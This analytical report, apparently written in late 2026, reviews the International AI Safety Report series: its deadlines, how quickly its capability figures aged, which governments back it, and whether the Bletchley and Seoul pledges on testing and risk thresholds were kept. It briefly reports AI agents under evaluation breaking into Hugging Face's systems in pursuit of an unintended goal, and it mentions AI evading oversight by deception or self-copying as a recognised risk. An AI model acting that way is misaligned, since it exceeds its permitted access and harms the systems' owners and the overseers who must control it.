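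One objection is that the government chose the two-stage plan three months after making the promise, which let it define "delivered" in a way it was likely to meet. Another is that Bengio excluded companies and most civil society groups from the first round, so the interim report was less inclusive than the full one. Both objections carry less weight because the full report was published.

### Twelve days early or 29 days late

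The full edition was ready for the Paris summit, but the February 2024 timetable had scheduled it for the last quarter of that year, and the government missed that deadline by 29 days. Its May press release had already left some leeway, saying the final report was expected "by the end of 2024" in one place and "in time for the AI Action Summit" in another. These became different deadlines once France scheduled the summit for February 2025.

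The delay did little practical harm, since delegates still had the report before they met. But it could have decided the answer to a forecasting question, as the following examples show. Someone might have asked any of them in November 2023 except the last, which could only have been written after the timetable came out.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Bengio's team publish any version before the next summit? | Yes |
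| Will it publish a version without the label "interim" before the next summit? | No, Seoul came about eight months too early |
| Will it publish such a version before the summit in France? | Yes, with 12 days to spare |
| Will it publish such a version within a year of the promise? | No, it was 88 days late |
| Will it publish the second version by the end of 2024? | No, it was 29 days late |

The answer is yes to two of these questions and no to the other three. The first question is closest to the wording of the promise, and the third matches what the government later said it was aiming for. Each "no" depends on a condition that is not in the Chair's statement, either a calendar date or a ban on interim versions.

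A deadline tied to an event also moves when the event does. The two summits were first planned for about April and November 2024, but took place in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. Neither the interim report nor the full one would have been ready by the original dates. There is no sign that any government postponed a summit for the report's sake, and the writers may have planned around the new dates. But each report was finished only days before its summit, and the same team might well have missed a fixed deadline.

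### How quickly the editions age

The clause on sustaining a shared understanding has no deadline, so anyone assessing it has to decide what would count as failure. At minimum, the series has to continue. A stricter test is whether the latest edition gives policymakers a roughly accurate picture of what AI can do.

By this test the first full edition was already out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI's o3 results had come out in the 55 days between the end of writing and publication. In a note on them, Bengio described a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They suggested that a model could overcome earlier limitations with more computing power for each problem. This was expensive, but researchers were already bringing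 the cost down, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that January.

Bengio was more cautious about the dangers. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would do on open-ended work, and there was no evidence yet to confirm or rule out major new risks. The note has held up well. Nine months later, the first Key Update described the use of extra computing power when models answer as one of the main reasons for the year's progress. But the note was a page and a half of corrections in front of a text that no longer described the best models, and readers had to work out for themselves which of the later chapters it affected.

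The figures for AI agents have gone out of date even faster. A common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In October 2025 Bengio reported that the best time horizon at a 50% success rate had risen in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" do some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The February figure is lower because it is for tasks that agents complete reliably, not just half the time.

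Even so, the half-hour figure soon became misleading. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the leading model in January had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. By 5 March, a month after the report came out, METR estimated about 12 hours for that model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

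In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and much worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

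According to Newsroom America, time horizons in METR's original data double every four months. At that rate they grow eightfold in a year, so the figure in an annual report is too low by a factor of about eight when the next report replaces it. An update after six months would reduce the largest error to a factor of about three. Cotra gives a slower long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year, which still makes a year-old figure too low by a factor of almost four.

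These factors apply to test tasks, and real work may be different. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a report on what agents do in workplaces would stay accurate for longer than one that relies on benchmarks.

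This also helps to explain why the series' caution about capabilities has outlasted its numbers, which were out of date within a few months at most. Every publication since October 2025 that dealt with capabilities warned that performance was uneven and that test results overstated how useful the systems were in practice. A year later, METR's findings on judgment and Naam's figures both support that warning. A minister who read the 2026 edition that December would have had a fair idea of the kinds of risk involved, but would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

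### Is there a third edition?

Bengio introduced the Key Updates to deal with this problem, but there seems to have been none since the second full edition. The Australian government's page, last updated on 1 June 2026, still refers to two. That is weak evidence, because the page covers updates to the 2025 edition and might not include one to its successor, but there appears to have been no announcement of a further update either. By 5 December 2026, 305 days had passed since the second full edition. The longest earlier gap between publications was 259 days, between the first full edition and the first Key Update.

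No government appears to have announced that it has commissioned a third full edition. On the day the first came out, by contrast, the British government said that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025 and that it would keep running the secretariat. Bengio, the British minister for AI and an Indian minister wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and none of them mentions a further edition. The most encouraging sign is a notice on the British government's page for the 2025 edition that "updates and future reports" will appear on the report's own website. The notice shows an intention to continue when it was written, but gives no edition or date.

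Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety as well as AI security. Its account of the difficulty facing governments, that clear evidence may come too late to act on, is close to the "evidence dilemma" in Bengio's own series. Governments with limited money and patience might decide that one such report is enough, although the narrower scope of the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition was meant to leave room for both.

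The next natural deadline is the Geneva summit on 21 June 2027. Planning for the second full edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, so a third edition on the same schedule would have had to start by the middle of 2026. If nobody has begun, there is still time for a smaller report. Bengio's team produced the interim report in six and a half months, and a report on that schedule would have to start by about 5 December 2026 to be ready for Geneva.

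## Which governments back the report, and what they do with it

A third edition will probably appear only if enough governments still want one. About 30 governments take part in the series, which press reports usually describe as "backing" it. Each government nominates someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, the nominee can comment on the drafts, and Bengio lists the nominee and the country at the front of the report. Taking part commits a government to very little and does not mean that it endorses any finding or policy.

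Some accounts overstate governments' involvement. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, described the 2026 edition as drawing on over 100 experts "nominated or supported by" more than 30 countries and organisations. Those countries and organisations nominated only the panel's 32 members. Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers himself.

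Nominees also interpret the role differently. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, said he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025).

The closest thing to a political endorsement is the ministers' foreword. In all three long reports, it carries the names of a British minister and a minister from the country hosting the next summit. In January 2025, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK jointly called the first full edition "a tool to inform policy on AI safety". Only four governments (Britain, South Korea, France and India) have put a minister's name to the report, and each had an interest in promoting it because it was hosting a summit or running the secretariat.

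### The panel from 2024 to 2026

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
| Seats without a nominee | None | None | Australia, Philippines | None |
| American nominee | Saif Khan, Commerce Department | Saif Khan, Commerce Department | Abby Warren, Commerce Department | None, country not listed |
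| China | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |

Apart from the American departure, the panel has been stable. Of the 32 people Bengio listed in May 2024, 27 were also on the British government's list of July 2025. Most of the other changes look like ordinary staff turnover. The UK replaced its government chief scientific adviser with the chief scientific adviser of the department that runs the report, and the United Arab Emirates replaced one official with another. Australia and the Philippines had filled their empty seats by February 2026.

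This stability is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because a government stays on the panel unless it acts to leave, and its nominee counts as one of the 29 even without reading a draft.

### The United States leaves

Bengio's first full edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The American nominee to the panel advising Bengio was still Saif Khan, who had held the seat under Joe Biden. The new administration kept the seat at first, and the panel's July 2025 list has Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, in Khan's place.

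Bengio still listed 30 countries on the panel in October 2025 and again in the second Key Update on 25 November. By 3 February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed 29. The United States therefore probably left in those ten weeks, although the staff may have copied the figure of 30 from one update to the next without checking it.

Bengio confirmed the withdrawal to Harry Booth of TIME that February. He said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but had declined to sign the final one. No government literally signs the report, so this presumably means the Americans did not want their country's name on it. Bengio did not give a reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to TIME.

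Booth suggested that the administration may have disliked something in the text, or may simply have been retreating from international agreements, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Neither explanation fits perfectly. If it was retreating from international agreements in general, it is a little odd that its officials commented on drafts, though they may have done so before anyone senior took an interest. If it objected to a particular passage, nobody has said which one, and the panel's rules allowed the milder step of recording a dissent.

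A third possible reason for leaving is the administration's hostility to talk of AI safety. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", as quoted in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. But the administration still had a nominee five months after that speech, so hostility alone cannot explain when it left. A general retreat seems slightly more likely than a quarrel over the text, because a government that disliked one finding would have had little reason to give up its seat.

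Booth called the move largely symbolic, which is accurate as far as the writing of the report goes. The writers Bengio listed in November 2025 included people at Harvard, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California, Berkeley. American AI companies kept reviewing drafts. A week after the 2026 edition came out, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a seminar on it, where Stephen Casper of MIT presented the material on safeguards.

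The report lost an official whose job was to promote its findings inside the US government, which has the most authority over leading AI developers. It also lost one of its strongest selling points, that the United States and China had both put their names to the same account of the risks. Bengio told TIME that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### China stays

China has been on every list. Its nominee on the first three was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xu's article suggests part of the report's appeal to China. Xu pointed out that the 2026 edition highlighted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and the narrowing gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones. A government that wants recognition as a serious AI power gets some from a report like this, without having to endorse any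 policies, since the report recommends none.

China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). China can easily support this organization and keep its seat on Bengio's panel. The seat is a sign that China finds the report useful or harmless, but it is little evidence of which institution China would choose if it had to.

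### The search for a permanent home

The British government has promised to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term home, and it repeats this promise on its page for the first full edition, by Bengio and colleagues. The promise doesn't specify a candidate, a deadline or a procedure for choosing a home, so Britain can keep it by continuing to provide the secretariat for as long as the countries fail to agree on one.

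Nearly two years later, no government appears to have announced a new host. So far, only the web page has moved, from the British government's site to the report's own site.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is now the obvious candidate. The General Assembly created it by consensus, and its mandate excludes military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, and no more than two members may share a nationality. The United States, China and Germany have two each, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members serve three years in a personal capacity, so the two Americans' places do not depend on their government continuing to nominate someone.

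The two projects already share people. The UN panel's members elected Bengio as a co-chair on 3 March 2026, a month after the second full edition appeared. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the new panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on every list of Bengio's advisory panel up to July 2025. The projects' rules on independence are also similar, since the UN does not review or approve its panel's findings.

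Pouget and colleagues had warned against such a merger in their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They thought that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on risks and still not gain the legitimacy that the UN's universal membership can give. They expected that if one organisation produced both a broad report and a narrow one on advanced AI, the narrow one would lose speed and focus.

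The UN panel's first months give some reason to doubt this. According to Tanner and colleagues, the plan in July 2026 was for briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. But the first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded in its press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), that stopping this incident was "no assurance" that people could reliably control AI agents.

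The brief was an "advance unedited version", and one quick publication does not show that the UN can keep publishing this quickly. Still, it serves much the same purpose as Bengio's Key Updates, on a subject central to his series, and there seems to have been no Key Update on the incident. If the UN panel covers frontier risks within weeks or months, as well as the broader questions Bengio left to it, governments have less reason to pay for a separate report.

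In its FAQ, the UN justifies the panel by describing a "specific gap that no existing body currently addresses" and contrasting the panel with one-off reports and time-limited initiatives. It does not mention Bengio's series. By then Bengio's team had published two full reports and two updates on much the same subject, so the gap was smaller than the UN suggests. The UN's point about permanence is fairer, but not decisive. Participants in a dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the panel itself has a three-year remit, and that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum to which it reports, has a mandate to meet only once more.

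Timing is another difficulty. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for that forum's meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*. The Geneva AI summit follows in June. To have a third edition ready for the summit, Bengio would have to finish leading two international reports at almost the same time, for many of the same readers. The participating countries may never choose a home for his series, and the UN panel may gradually take over its subject.

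### Did it build a shared understanding?

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of the risks. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, told the Washington seminar that policymakers had faced many questions about AI with "not a lot of consensus" on the technical realities.

Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* emphasised that the contributors disagreed in 2024 about the likelihood of large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. In the 2026 edition, they described "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. But Bengio chose most of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across the field would be. Yann LeCun, for example, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S.", did not contribute to the first full edition.

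The best evidence about policymakers comes from a meeting on 23 July 2026, part of a series of dialogues on AI cooperation. Participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of Bengio's report and the UN panel's. Both reports discuss biosecurity, disruption to jobs, threats to personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both find gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before a system is released.

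This is encouraging, but it is only the impression of a small group who spoke anonymously. The similarity of the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio led the work on both.

Governments now seem to agree on what the dangers are, but not on how urgent they are. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, the American representative, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and called for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

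### Citing the report and acting on it

No government appears to have publicly named the report as a reason for doing something it had not already planned. That is the evidence one would want to show that the report changed a decision. The report has received plenty of attention, but most of it was not closely connected to any decision.

Governments have used the report most regularly at summits. The organisers presented the interim report in Seoul and the first full edition in Paris, and the second edition had its own session in New Delhi. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said before the Seoul summit that the work would "play a substantial role informing our discussions", a claim outsiders can hardly check. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published on the day of the report's release, Bengio said he did not expect treaties from New Delhi but hoped the meeting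 would help countries coordinate informally.

National governments have mostly relayed the findings. In its summary of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the Australian industry department concluded that developers, researchers and policymakers needed to adopt "appropriate risk management practices", but it did not announce any of its own.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, discussed the report on stage with Bengio on 20 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Teo compared AI with aviation, saying that Singapore does not make aircraft but could not run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain them. She said knowledge about safety had to become "operable guardrails", and gave the example of a law that requires online services to remove harmful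 AI-generated images once someone notifies them.

Teo seems to have used that law to show that her government was already dealing with a problem the report describes. Singapore had introduced the law the year before, so the 2026 edition cannot have prompted it. The 2025 edition could have, since it has a chapter on harm from fake content, but Teo did not say so.

The report has had a clearer influence on research, through the Singapore Consensus, although Bengio was involved in both. In Europe, too, the report's influence is hard to trace because some of the same people were involved. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Daniel Privitera, then the report's lead writer, was a vice-chair. If an idea appears in both documents, it may have reached the code through the report, or the same people may have brought it to both.

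Backing the report does not go together with stricter policy either. The EU has a nominee on the panel, but in 2026 it postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. The United States had already left the panel when Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The comparison is rough, because the EU's high-risk rules mostly concern particular uses of AI rather than frontier models.

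The report's supporters cannot yet point to a decision that would have gone differently without it. It may still have had effects that outsiders cannot see, because an official who reads it and drops a bad idea has no reason to tell anyone, and a minister would rather take credit for a policy than give it to a group of scientists.

### Criticisms of the content

Some of the sharpest criticism of the report has come from people who worked on it, and much of that criticism concerns what it leaves out. When the interim report appeared, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, one of its senior advisers, called for action on "present day harms such as bias, disinformation and national security risks" as well as preparation for more powerful systems. The 2026 edition, however, dropped the chapter on bias. Alondra Nelson, another senior adviser, drew attention at the New Delhi session to manipulation,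 anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion.

Bengio has made a similar complaint about the wider debate, telling Transformer that people paid too little attention to how companies could use AI to create monopolies, or how politicians could use it to increase their hold on power. But his 2026 edition, released the same day, had no chapter on market concentration, although the 2025 edition had one.

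The usual reply is that the UN panel now covers these subjects, and it does cover this one to some extent. The panel found in its preliminary report that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A specialised report on frontier risks is also easier to keep current than one on everything. But this defence depends on policymakers reading both reports, and on the UN panel surviving beyond its first term.

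Sceptics have the opposite worry, that work on AI safety gives too much space to speculative dangers. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who helped write the first full edition, said the field had shifted in recent years from evidence towards "speculation and existential risks". He valued the report as an evidence-based overview and did not count it as part of this problem. He also thought it risky for governments to disavow safety altogether, because companies would then take more chances.

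Loss of control is the subject most open to this charge, and events have strengthened the report's case. Bengio said in February 2026 that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In his view, all the conditions for losing control of an AI system were then present in the Hugging Face incident that summer. The agents had picked up a goal their developers did not intend, they were able to act on it, and their surroundings gave them the opportunity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also drew the more mundane lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident justifies a chapter on the subject, but it does not show how likely the worst outcomes are.

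A more practical objection is that the report stops short of the policy choices ministers have to make. According to Digital Watch's summary of the New Delhi session, Bengio and Nelson both saw a missing layer between scientific evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing between them. The Bletchley statement would allow this, since it rules out recommendations but not descriptions of options.

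The argument against including a chapter on policy options is that even a neutral list is political, because someone has to decide what goes on it. In July 2026 the co-chairs of the UN panel, including Bengio, declined to make recommendations because they said this would politicise the panel's work. A chapter on options would probably help small governments most, as they have few experts to work out what a finding means for the law. But the report could lose some of its backers, who have found it easy to support because doing so doesn't commit them to any action.

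## What became of the pledges to test and limit AI

Bengio's team delivered its report, but governments and companies only partly kept the promises they made at the same summits to test AI models and limit them. A common view is that these promises came to nothing, and Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told TIME in August 2025 that "voluntary commitments are just not working". His criticism fits some pledges better than others. Governments got little access to unreleased models in the first months after Bletchley and a good deal more later. Ministers do not appear to have produced the risk thresholds they planned at Seoul. Most of the companies that promised a safety framework published one, but four of the leading ones have since weakened their promises to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

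| Pledge | Made by | Date and deadline | Central words | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See that outsiders test frontier models | 10 countries and the EU | 2 November 2023, no deadline | "recognise their increasing role" | Partly kept, mainly by Britain and the United States |
| Work with governments on those tests | 10 companies | 2 November 2023, no deadline | "collaborate on testing the next generation" | Partly kept, very unevenly |
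| Identify thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | 22 May 2024, due before the Paris summit | "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" | Apparently not kept |
| Publish a safety framework | 16 companies, later 20 | 21 May 2024, due by the Paris summit | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Kept by 12 of 20, some of them late or incompletely |
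| Stop if risks stay above the thresholds | The same companies | 21 May 2024, no deadline | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | No known breach, but at least four companies have weakened it |

### The Bletchley testing statement

On 2 November 2023, the day it announced Bengio's report, the UK government published a statement on safety testing on behalf of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The countries included the United States, France and Japan, but not China. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of AI models for risks to national security, safety and society.

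The governments were a little more specific about their own part. They recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

No company promised to hand over a model, and the statement contains no deadline or minimum number of tests. Most of the leading developers are American, so the words about models developed at home, read literally, gave Britain no role in testing models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its role in testing Google DeepMind's models was arguable, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Yet the British government wanted its new AI Safety Institute to be ready for the next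 generation of models, "including those which will be deployed next year".

British ministers described the agreement more ambitiously elsewhere. In the UK government's press release, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models "before and after they are released". The UK government (2023) wrote in its summary of the summit that participants had agreed to "state-led testing" before release. The testing statement does not require states to lead the testing, and testing by an independent private evaluator would satisfy it. Later critics often judge companies against these stronger descriptions.

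Some governments were cautious even on the day. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new institute. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### Who got access in 2024

Three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give access to their systems before release had not yet done so, according to a late April 2024 Politico investigation cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, identified the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had let the British institute test a model before release.

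Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves".

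UK AISI itself gave a more positive account in May, saying it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". The two accounts could both be true if that model came from Google DeepMind. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI. It had no legal power to demand access, and officials thought companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". The total doesn't show how many models the institute tested before release, because it also tested models that were already public, as it had in April.

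The best evidence that the agreement could work came at the end of 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings on both. The two companies had signed access agreements with the American institute that August. The tests covered only two models, but they matched the Bletchley statement closely because the developers' home government took part, worked with another government and saw the models before the public did.

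### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only company that had given Britain early access to its models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its pledge.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and within days gave it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, came 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google also mentioned outside testers without naming them. It did not name them in its later technical reports either, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

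In an open letter that PauseAI published on 29 August, the parliamentarians called this a "failure to honour" the commitments that Google and other companies had made at Seoul. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute. But it also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release.

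How serious this was depends on the promise in question. At Seoul the companies had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks. Neither promise has a deadline, so Google can say it kept the first one late. Its silence about the British institute is harder to defend, because confirming a government's involvement only when journalists ask hardly counts as explaining it. PauseAI itself concluded, more mildly than the letter, that Google had violated "the spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment.

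The Bletchley statement is a weaker basis for complaint. It calls for tests before and after release, and the British government could test this model only afterwards. But Google also gave the model to Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and tests by such firms would count under the statement if they took place early enough. Google did not say when those tests took place. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the company had run its own safety tests before the experimental release, but outsiders cannot check this.

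Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". By the end of August, xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Miller said PauseAI had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby.

In all these cases the company decided which models its promise covered, or when it began to apply. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation, partly to align with the Trump administration.

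### American access in 2026

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was expanding its own access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will evaluate the companies' models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Together these agreements cover most of the leading American developers. Trump's June order then added the voluntary framework for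 early access.

The government has gone beyond testing models to restricting them. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5 within days. The department later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic was able to restore Fable 5 on 1 July. Any tests officials ran before its release had not settled their concerns. No government at Bletchley had claimed the power to withdraw a model from the market.

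The American agreements fit the text of the Bletchley pledge well, though whether they count as keeping it depends on the test used. The US government is arranging evaluations of American models before release, under its own rules and with national security as a main concern. A prediction made in November 2023 that the United States would be doing this by the end of 2026 should prove correct.

The summit did much less to cause it. NIST says CAISI renegotiated its partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, both domestic. Bletchley did have some influence, since Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, welcomed the prospect there of the British and American institutes working "in lockstep". But the administration that signed the 2026 agreements had already left Bengio's panel, and it is hard to believe it was trying to honour a summit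 statement from the Biden years.

The agreements also do little to fulfil the international part of the pledge. The governments at Bletchley planned to share test results with countries where a model would be used, and to work towards common methods and standards. Classified testing makes sharing harder, and results that officials in Australia or Italy may never see give them little reassurance.

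The companies' record is just as uneven. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, had a panel of seven experts grade nine developers on evidence collected up to June 2026. The panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment, which includes outside testing before release. Meta received a D+, xAI a D- and Mistral an F. All six had joined the testing statement. The grades also cover practices nobody promised at Bletchley, such as paying people to report weaknesses in a model, so they are only a rough guide to whether the companies kept to the statement.

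### The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit, governments turned from testing models to deciding which risks would count as severe. Ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They also wanted to define the capabilities that could create such risks, and to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

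According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not use the word "shared" in their own passages on thresholds. They described a plan and an ambition, so failing to deliver would be more a disappointment than a broken promise.

Although the aim was to limit AI, this was closer to a pledge to produce something than a pledge to behave in a certain way, because the ministers had promised a set of proposals by a deadline. In the same statement, they looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report, which was due before the same summit. Bengio's team met that deadline. The ministers do not appear to have published any proposals by then or in the 22 months since. Officials may have circulated a confidential paper, which would technically count as "proposals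 for consideration", but there is no public sign of one.

The ministers made a start at Seoul by naming two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was giving terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was an AI system's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To turn these into thresholds, somebody would have had to decide how much help is too much and how to measure it.

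Governments have since left most of that work to the companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe two sets of rules that refer to company frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that can set its own threshold may set it high or describe it vaguely. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

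The Commerce Department cited national security when it suspended Fable 5 as part of the American restrictions of 2026. There was still no internationally agreed threshold for it to apply.

### Which companies published a safety framework

The companies had promised more than the ministers, and in plainer language. On 21 May 2024, 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep the risk below them, and what it would do if a model reached them. The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so outsiders were meant to be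 able to hold companies to these commitments.

The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More joined later, bringing the final number to 20. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

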